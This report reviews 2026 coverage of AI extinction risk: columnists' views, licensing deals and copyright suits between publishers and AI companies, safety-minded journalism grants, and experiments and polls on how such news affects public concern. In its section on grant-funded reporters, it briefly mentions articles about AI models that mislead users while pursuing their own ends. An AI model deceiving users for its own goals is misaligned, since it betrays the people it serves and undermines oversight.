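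Price's criticism is strongest against Nature's wording. The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which implies that extinction is not an actual risk. Price argues that the journal could not have had the expertise to be so certain when leading scientists disagreed. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do much more harm than worrying needlessly.

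Price's reply is weaker on the effects of doomsday talk itself. When he quotes Nature's sentence about the all-powerful machine, he replaces the words about competition between nations with an ellipsis. Yet an arms race that ends in catastrophic war would also be a "big bang", so by his own rule even a small chance that doomsday talk contributes to such a race deserves attention. The rule also establishes only that the risk is worth examining, not whether a government should pause AI, license it or pay for more safety research.

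### Columnists in the autumn of 2026

Several established columnists took the danger seriously after Coxon's resignation. John Thornhill of the Financial Times argued in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that people should pay attention when companies admit to releasing powerful models they do not fully understand and cannot control. He expects that, without stronger safeguards, a disaster will set off a public backlash and excessive regulation. This argument gives readers who care only about technical progress a reason to support caution, even if they don't believe AI could cause extinction.

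A column in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), comes closer to Price's position. It calls slowing innovation the right decision, though one that will be hard both practically and politically. Dobie's (2026) Newsday column, *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, looks at how people responded to earlier warnings that their own behaviour could destroy them. The historian Timothy Garton Ash was similarly alarmed before Coxon resigned. His August newsletter from Silicon Valley, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), reports that experts there expect AI to start training its own successors within a couple of years.

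Other writers were just as worried about AI but rejected the extinction story. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, but says none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares fear of extinction to panic over Covid, but the comparison could also support that fear, since Covid killed millions of people. In a second essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the real dispute is over framing, not probabilities, because the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate.

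A columnist's view on extinction is not enough to predict the remedy they will favor. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses superintelligence but still wants outside intervention, because he thinks the labs' pursuit of it leads to reckless experiments. Miotti wants a ban because he thinks superintelligence is possible.

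A ban on superintelligence would need a workable definition of the term. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill lacks one, because its sponsors themselves say that AI already in use has the traits it would prohibit. If that is right, the bill has a serious fault, but a narrower definition could fix it without abandoning the ban.

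Writers who otherwise disagree often distrust AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but not rules designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the prospect that the people building AI might decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than extinction. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI more secretive and concentrate it in fewer hands.

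If companies cannot write the rules, governments have to, but Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, doubts that governments can. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, he argues that the technology is developing too fast for the people who build it to understand, let alone lawmakers.

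## Money between news organisations, AI companies and foundations

Many outlets that report on AI companies have a financial interest in the subject. Some publishers license their articles to AI companies, and others are suing those companies for using articles without permission. Some newsrooms host reporters funded by foundations worried about catastrophic risk. Contracts, court filings and grant records show who pays whom, but are much weaker evidence of whether the money changes what journalists write.

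### What a licence gives each side

AI companies use articles in two ways, and a licence can cover either or both. For training, a company copies articles into the collection of text that a model learns from. For display, a chatbot looks up articles after a user asks a question and answers with a summary or short extract, usually with a link. When a contract ends, the company can stop displaying a publisher's articles at once, but it can't easily remove their influence from a model it has already trained.

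The publisher receives money, links and often access to the company's AI tools. In return, the AI company gets recent and paywalled articles, and protection from lawsuits over the uses the contract covers.

Links in AI answers may bring publishers few readers. In Portside's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026), Jason Pramas, whose non-profit is suing OpenAI, cites a Pew Research Center study of Google searches. People clicked on another website in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one, and they clicked a source link inside the summary in only about 1% of searches that had one. ChatGPT's users may behave differently.

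The best-known deals are as follows:

| Date | Publisher | AI company | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider, Bild) | OpenAI | Tens of millions of euros |
| April 2024 | Financial Times | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| May 2024 | News Corp (The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London) | OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
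| May 2024 | The Atlantic | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| May 2024 | Vox Media (Vox, The Verge) | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| February 2025 | The Guardian | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| May 2025 | The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

The Wall Street Journal reported the sums for Amazon and for News Corp, its own parent company. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI counts more than 20 publications among its partners but gives no prices.

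News Corp's deal is worth about $50 million a year, or 0.5% of its roughly $10 billion in annual revenue. Amazon's payments are about 1% of The New York Times's revenue. Neither publisher depends on this income, though a small outlet with a similar deal might.

The Times sells Amazon the right to train AI models on its articles and to display summaries of them in products such as Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. It is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the same kinds of use.

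### The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build competing products. Judge Sidney Stein let the case go ahead in March 2025 (OPB, 2025). The following month, the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases in his Manhattan court (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

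OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the market for the work.

The fair use argument is mostly about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that publishers write for human readers, whereas OpenAI copied articles to extract patterns of language and facts, which nobody owns. It relies on two Californian rulings from June 2025 that training by Anthropic and Meta was fair use.

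The Times replies that the plaintiffs in California had not shown that AI output competed with their work, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) explains. It also wants Stein to follow precedents from higher courts. (Axios discloses at the end of the article that it has its own licensing agreement with OpenAI.)

The publishers argue that chatbots replace news sites, and they quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" and don't just supply links (MLex, *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026). *Court Filing Shows OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions”* (Walker, 2026) reports that executives thought millions of people might see the product as "theft of unprecedented proportions". This is evidence of how they expected the public to react, but it doesn't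 settle whether the copying was legal.

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%. Experts for three of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts to try to make the models reproduce articles. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles. These rates matter less to the claim about training, because OpenAI copies an article when it adds it to the training data, whatever the chatbot later writes.

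An economist working for OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. PPC Land notes that traffic figures and revenue comparisons are redacted in the public filings, so outsiders cannot fully assess the dispute over lost readers.

The parties also disagree about ChatGPT's fetching of live web pages to answer questions. OpenAI argues that this is fair use and that publishers gave implied permission. The publishers deny both points, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If Stein agreed with the foundation, AI companies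 would still need licences for some displays of articles, but not for training.

Publishers that have sold licences also have an interest in whether courts rule that training is fair use, because such a ruling would leave them with less to sell when their contracts come up for renewal.

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI the day before. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November, but by mid-November he had not ruled on fair use. Any trial would probably be in 2027.

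Each side has accused the other of misconduct. In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports. In October, they withdrew a study after OpenAI pointed out that the publishers' lawyers had paid for it.

OpenAI also accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The publishers are claiming damages for each of 10.8 million works. American law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion. Courts can count a whole newspaper issue as one work, however, which would reduce the total.

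### Other publishers' suits

The digital publisher Ziff Davis is also suing OpenAI in Stein's court. Its websites carried instructions for automated programs not to copy them, and Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI illegally bypassed a technological barrier by ignoring those instructions. Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. He also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. Ziff Davis's copyright claims over training remain and are part of the September motions.

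The websites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI, accusing it of removing copyright information from their articles but not of copyright infringement. According to GZERO Media, a judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because the websites had not shown any harm, but left them free to file again.

Sixty smaller publishers, with more than 500 outlets between them, have since jointly filed another lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Pramas's organisation, the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism, is one of them.

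The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI, published a column by Natasha Lennard that called AI executives' doomsaying a distraction. The lawsuit gives the publisher an interest in OpenAI's reputation, though it doesn't make the column's argument wrong.

### Gifts from AI companies

OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls the company the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. It has given $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Anthropic has not made similar gifts. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, discloses that he has advised two organisations that distribute OpenAI's money.

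The Lenfest Institute runs a fellowship programme for using AI in newsrooms. In September 2026, OpenAI promised the institute another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The credits give newsrooms a reason to build their tools around OpenAI's models.

Tofel regards the gifts as marketing that may also weaken support for regulation, but he does not tell newsrooms to refuse them. He advises newsrooms to spend a comparable amount on scrutinising AI companies, and to name OpenAI to readers even when the money came through an intermediary.

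OpenAI went further in April 2026 by buying TBPN, a daily technology talk show. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) puts the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Unlike editors at outlets that receive licence fees or grants, TBPN's hosts now work for a company they cover.

### The Tarbell Center and Transformer

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that started in 2022, is a prominent funder on the safety side. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement.

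The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's main programme trains journalists and places them in newsrooms for nine months. The 2026 fellowship offers stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for senior fellows (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*). Host newsrooms have included The Guardian, Bloomberg, Time and NBC News.

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor notes that the foundation has ties to Anthropic, so its interests aren't simply opposed to the AI industry's. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists as donors the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful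 AI systems.

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Grants can pay for new reporting teams and series, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, lists two grants to the American public broadcaster NPR:

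- $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who wrote about Bing's chatbot for The New York Times in 2023
- $250,000 for a desk that covers politics, money and power.

Tarbell says it keeps two firewalls, one between its donors and its work and one between itself and the newsrooms it funds. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

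Transformer, the newsletter that compared the AI bills in Congress, belongs to Tarbell. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's main funder. Under its published rules, funders cannot choose or review stories, and Transformer discloses the relationship when it covers a funder. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover.

Transformer also publishes its starting assumptions. It holds that AI capable of transforming society may be close, and that such AI could pose risks to society as a whole. Readers can take these views into account, which is harder with a newspaper that doesn't state its own.

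Tarbell's rules restrict interference in stories, but its grants can still change coverage because they are meant to affect which subjects journalists cover. In its appeal on the funding website Manifund, Tarbell argues that newsrooms will probably not cover AI urgently enough unless someone intervenes.

### Other grant-funded AI reporting

The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that pays for reporting, runs an AI Accountability Network. Its fellows mostly investigate AI that already affects people, in areas such as policing and welfare. Karen Hao, the author of *Empire of AI*, has led its training for journalists. The Center's grants could draw reporters towards present harms, as Tarbell's could towards future ones.

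Kelsey Piper was working for Vox's Future Perfect section when she exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. The section began in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and in 2022 it also accepted a grant from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Despite the grant, Piper published a damaging interview with him that November, and she disclosed the funding in it. FTX had already collapsed by then, so he could no longer offer or withhold money.

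### Complaints about grant-funded reporters

NBC News's report on OpenAI's legal demands to non-profits led to the best-documented dispute over funding. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, and that NBC then added a disclosure.

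OpenAI did not dispute the reporting itself, according to Tani. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused the company of trying to discredit the story instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. These replies address the charge of interference, but readers should have known about the connection from the start. NBC's late disclosure shows that a funder relies on the newsroom to carry out its policy.

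Tani thought that fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but he advised editors to be cautious about reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor, his employer, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Other critics attack the programme as a whole. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a partisan newsletter article, stresses Moskovitz's donations to Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* offers more evidence. It reviews articles by the 2025 fellows and finds that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects.

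That finding has no comparison group, and other reporters covering AI also write about safety and regulation. Most of the examples, including deepfakes, eating disorders, cheating and the energy used by data centres, are not about catastrophe. Only the articles on models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends are directly relevant to loss of control.

The Examiner's point about staffing is stronger. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. When newsrooms are shrinking, outside money can affect which subjects still have a reporter.

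### Does the money change coverage?

Several outlets have more than one tie, which makes it hard to attribute their coverage to any one tie. A blank cell in the table does not rule out a tie.

| Outlet | Suing | Licensing to | Safety-minded grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | OpenAI, Microsoft | Amazon | |
| The Intercept | OpenAI | | |
| The Guardian | | OpenAI | Tarbell fellow |
| The Verge | | OpenAI, through Vox Media | Tarbell fellows |
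| Axios | | OpenAI | |
| NPR | | | Tarbell grants |
| Transformer | | | Coefficient Giving, Tarbell |

The clearest effect of licensing deals is on publishers' business decisions. Semafor reported that many members of an American publishers' association had deals with OpenAI that made it hard for them to take legal action against the company.

Licensing deals have not stopped critical reporting. The Wall Street Journal and The Verge both belonged to companies that had deals with OpenAI when the Journal revealed that OpenAI had scrapped a model over safety concerns and The Verge interviewed Ronan Farrow about Sam Altman's honesty. OpenAI told Axios first about the dangerous abilities it could not rule out in its Astra model. Axios's licensing deal may have helped it get that story, but so may its many readers in Washington.

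**Lawsuits.** OpenAI complains that the Times barely covered the Californian fair use rulings of June 2025, which The Guardian, NPR and others reported fully. It also objects to the notices of the lawsuit that the Times puts in the middle of stories, which it sees as promoting the newspaper's legal arguments.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in making both complaints, but a researcher could test the complaint about the rulings by counting articles. The notices OpenAI cites have improved somewhat. The one from August 2024 gives only the Times's claim, while the two from late 2025 add that the companies deny it. Readers need to know about the lawsuit, so a short notice with both positions seems reasonable wherever it appears.

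Grants probably increase the amount of AI reporting, since they pay for reporters and programmes. Whether they also make stories more alarming is unknown. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer, but Tarbell now funds Roose's podcast.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. A better test of licences would compare outlets that signed a deal with similar outlets that did not, before and after the date of signing:

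effect = change at licensed outlets − change at unlicensed outlets

Suppose the share of OpenAI stories that are critical falls from 40% to 30% at outlets with an OpenAI licence and from 40% to 35% at the others. The estimated effect of the licence is the difference between the two changes, −10 − (−5), or −5 percentage points. The comparison is needed because other news can change coverage at the same time. Vox Media announced its OpenAI deal on 29 May 2024, 12 days after Vox published Piper's story on the exit agreements. Criticism could have fallen after the deal simply because coverage of the agreements had died down. Researchers should also check how the same outlets cover Google, since a deal with OpenAI ought to affect stories about OpenAI most.

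The best way to test whether grants affect coverage would be to compare stories by Tarbell fellows with stories by applicants who narrowly missed a place but still covered AI. Coders who could not see the bylines would record each story's subject, frame and sources. They should also check whether fellows scrutinise safety groups and their donors as closely as they scrutinise AI companies.

Even a good comparison of published articles would miss the stories that an editor dropped or a reporter never proposed. Researchers would have to interview journalists in confidence to find those stories, and ask the same questions at outlets that sue AI companies, license content to them or take grants.

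## What coverage does to its audience: experiments and surveys

In an experiment, researchers decide who reads which article, so they can tell whether reading it changed people's answers. Experiments on AI coverage have so far mostly found small changes. Surveys can follow people in ordinary life for months, but people choose their own news, which makes it much harder to tell cause from effect.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

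Nature's editors argued in 2023 that talk of doomsday distracts from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each experiment had the same basic design:

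1. The researchers divided participants into four groups.
2. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Another read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines.
3. Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

The headlines came from real news stories. ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

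In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure they call capability. They later decided that this question mixed up a problem's probability with its seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions about each problem, one on likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and one on impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, used all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

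| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
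| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few results would look significant by chance.

Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. That is only 6 or 7% of the scale's range.

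The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment they raised it slightly, the opposite of what distraction would do. The best evidence for distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no such fall, but it was not an exact repeat, because all its participants were American and they rated every statement instead of one of each kind.

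People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include human extinction. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to rate extinction above harms such as mass unemployment.

### What five headlines cannot show

The participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for months. They had also lived through the coverage of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably seen similar ones. The experiments cannot show how long the effect lasted or whether people would have chosen to read the stories.

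People can also rate themselves as more worried about everything at once, whereas a ranking would require them to put some concerns above others. The first two experiments included rankings, but the article tests the distraction argument using only the ratings.

Distraction could also happen in newsrooms without any change in readers' opinions, because an editor who puts extinction on the front page has less room for a story about biased hiring software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

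### Articles about factory robots

An alarming article can change readers' opinion of the article without much changing their opinion of its subject. For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle measured both effects in 1,151 people chosen to resemble Germany's working population. Each person read one of six short mock newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles dealt with jobs, safety or workers' autonomy, with a favourable and an unfavourable version for each topic.

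The framing strongly affected how people judged the articles, especially whether they found them frightening or reassuring, but it had much less effect on their views of the robots themselves (effect sizes of 0.383 and 0.050, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Perceptions of risk, however, changed more clearly than perceptions of benefit. On a seven-point scale, agreement that working with the robots carried significant risks averaged 3.37 after an unfavourable article and 3.01 after a favourable one. Brauner and colleagues also conclude that unfavourable articles caused perceived risks to weaken the appeal of perceived benefits. Their tables give the risk scores with conflicting signs, so that conclusion needs checking.

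The effect may not come from framing alone, because the two versions of an article also differed in their facts. The safety article, for example, described either a 30% fall or a 30% rise in serious injuries, depending on the version. Factory robots are a more familiar danger than loss of control over AI, so the effect may be a different size for news about catastrophe.

### Which warnings do people find compelling?

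In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October that year to find out which warnings would lead people to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public behind measures to reduce AI risk.

There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. A simple version of the score is:

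score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the scores are fairly precise. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the low ranking of existential risk does not apply to every warning of mass death.

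The method compares 18 messages with one another, so one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure concern before and after, so their evidence does not support their claim that existential messages fail to produce concern. Hoes and Gilardi, who had a control group, found that extinction headlines raised concern. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not check whether anyone went on to sign a petition or contact a politician.

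The sponsors had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, so they were testing a strategy they favoured. But they also worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do worse.

### Linking articles to the people who could have read them

*The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey with a content analysis to study the effect of real coverage in the Netherlands. The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same people repeatedly over that period. After quality checks, they had 1,212 respondents early in the year and 750 in the autumn.

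They did not know which articles anyone had read, so they estimated it. For each person, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used an outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey. They added up the results for all outlets and took the natural logarithm, which reduces the influence of extreme values:

exposure = ln [sum of (days of use per week × number of articles)]

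Suppose someone reads one newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week. If the newspaper published 12 articles about ChatGPT and the site published 10, that person's exposure score is ln(5 × 12 + 2 × 10) = ln 80, or about 4.4. To study attitudes, the researchers also took into account how positive or negative each outlet's sentences about ChatGPT were.

Exposure was linked to awareness of ChatGPT. Among otherwise average people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). By the autumn, 88% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT.

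People who used outlets with more negative coverage of ChatGPT did not become more likely to think that it would make society worse, and strong language about ChatGPT did not make people expect it to have a larger effect on society. Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic in the news or among the public. The tone of coverage stayed roughly stable, and people's expectations became slightly more favourable.

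The link between news exposure and awareness of ChatGPT does not prove that the news informed people. Someone who is curious about technology may read more news and also hear about ChatGPT from colleagues. The researchers reduced this problem by measuring exposure before awareness and controlling for factors including education, social media use and optimism about technology. They could not control for everything that makes people both read the news and follow technology. Asking people about ChatGPT several times may also have made them aware of it.

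The lack of a link with attitudes isn't conclusive either. The exposure score relied on people's own accounts of their usual habits at the start of the study, and errors in the score make real effects harder to find. The fourth round of the survey, in July and August, counted only articles from the previous four weeks, so it left out those published on 30 May, when the extinction statement came out. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people reacted to that warning.

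### News topics and reader comments

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, analysed 56,468 Korean news articles about generative AI from January 2023 to June 2024, along with 68,393 reader comments. For each article, they used the ten comments with the most likes minus dislikes.

Software sorted the articles and comments into topics. The main topics in the articles were business, robots, semiconductor companies and the stock market. Commenters also wrote about shares and technology companies, but they complained about short selling, regulation of games and cryptocurrency losses as well.

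The researchers then scored how closely the language in each topic matched descriptions of 22 risks, and treated scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful. The closest match was cybersecurity for the articles (0.576) and misuse for the comments (0.507). Kim and Jung conclude that the public emphasises misuse more than the media do. But the articles scored 0.558 for misuse, higher than the comments did, so the evidence for that difference is weak.

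Extinction was not one of the 22 risks. One commenter compared ChatGPT to the Terminator films and imagined machines keeping people as servants, but the software put this comment in the topic about cryptocurrency losses. Commenters could therefore have expressed fear of catastrophe without it appearing in the results.

Even a clear difference between articles and comments would not show that the news failed to influence readers. Most readers never comment, and popular comments may reflect the views of a small, active group. The study also did not follow individuals, so it could not show whether anyone's opinion changed.

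### Polls before and after September 2026

To see whether a wave of coverage changed opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it. The table includes only repeated questions, so a blank cell does not mean that nobody asked the question.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, before September | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% | | | |
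| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | | | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | | 31% | 39% | |

The Quinnipiac series is the most useful for judging the effect of Jacob Coxon's warning. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). After the September warnings it was 53%, which the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed. Most of the increase therefore came before Coxon resigned.

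His warning may still have had an effect. The question is about people's daily lives, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about whether AI helps them at work.

YouGov's question is closer to the subject, but its figures for all adults don't include September 2026. Concern fell from 46% in a YouGov poll in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by late 2024 (MarketingProfs). It was highest just after the open letter calling for a pause, which fits the idea that concern rises and falls with the news. But no count shows whether coverage of extinction fell in 2024, so nobody can yet compare the two trends.

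Concern then rose again, at least among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The increase can't be attributed to one wave of coverage, because the two figures are three years apart.

The pattern also doesn't match the coverage in the two groups' news outlets. Up to October 2024, right-biased American outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-biased ones. If people simply adopted the concerns they read about, conservatives' concern should have risen at least as much. Politicians may have had more influence, since Donald Trump called the danger a hoax while Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks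 of AI very serious.

Other surveys found that the public had become more worried about AI before September. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, though that only brought it back to about its 2023 level. In a June survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The survey also found growing worry about job losses, which could raise general concern about AI even without news about extinction.

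In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings as a response to that week's warnings, though worry there may also have been growing before them.

### How different wording creates false trends

Comparing differently worded polls can suggest a trend that does not exist. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) eleven months later. The two figures do not establish a ten-point rise, because fearing that something could happen is different from thinking it likely.

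The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well call that a moderate or even serious risk and still think extinction unlikely.

Changes in wording can also make fear appear to fall. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is lower than the 46% who were concerned about AI in 2023, but the later question did not mention AI.

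### Thinking a danger likely and putting it first

People can know about a danger without thinking it likely, or think it likely without ranking it above other problems. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, conducted in late May and early June 2026, about a quarter of American voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

In the June 2025 survey behind the message test, respondents in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If the coverage of September 2026 had an agenda-setting effect, it should have moved AI up such a ranking. None of the polls above included the same ranking both before and after that month, so this remains untested.

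People who know more about AI may be more concerned about it. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. They may have learned about the danger from the news, or they may have studied AI because it already worried them.

People's concern about extinction is not enough to show which policies they want. In Quinnipiac's September poll, most respondents were concerned about human survival, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

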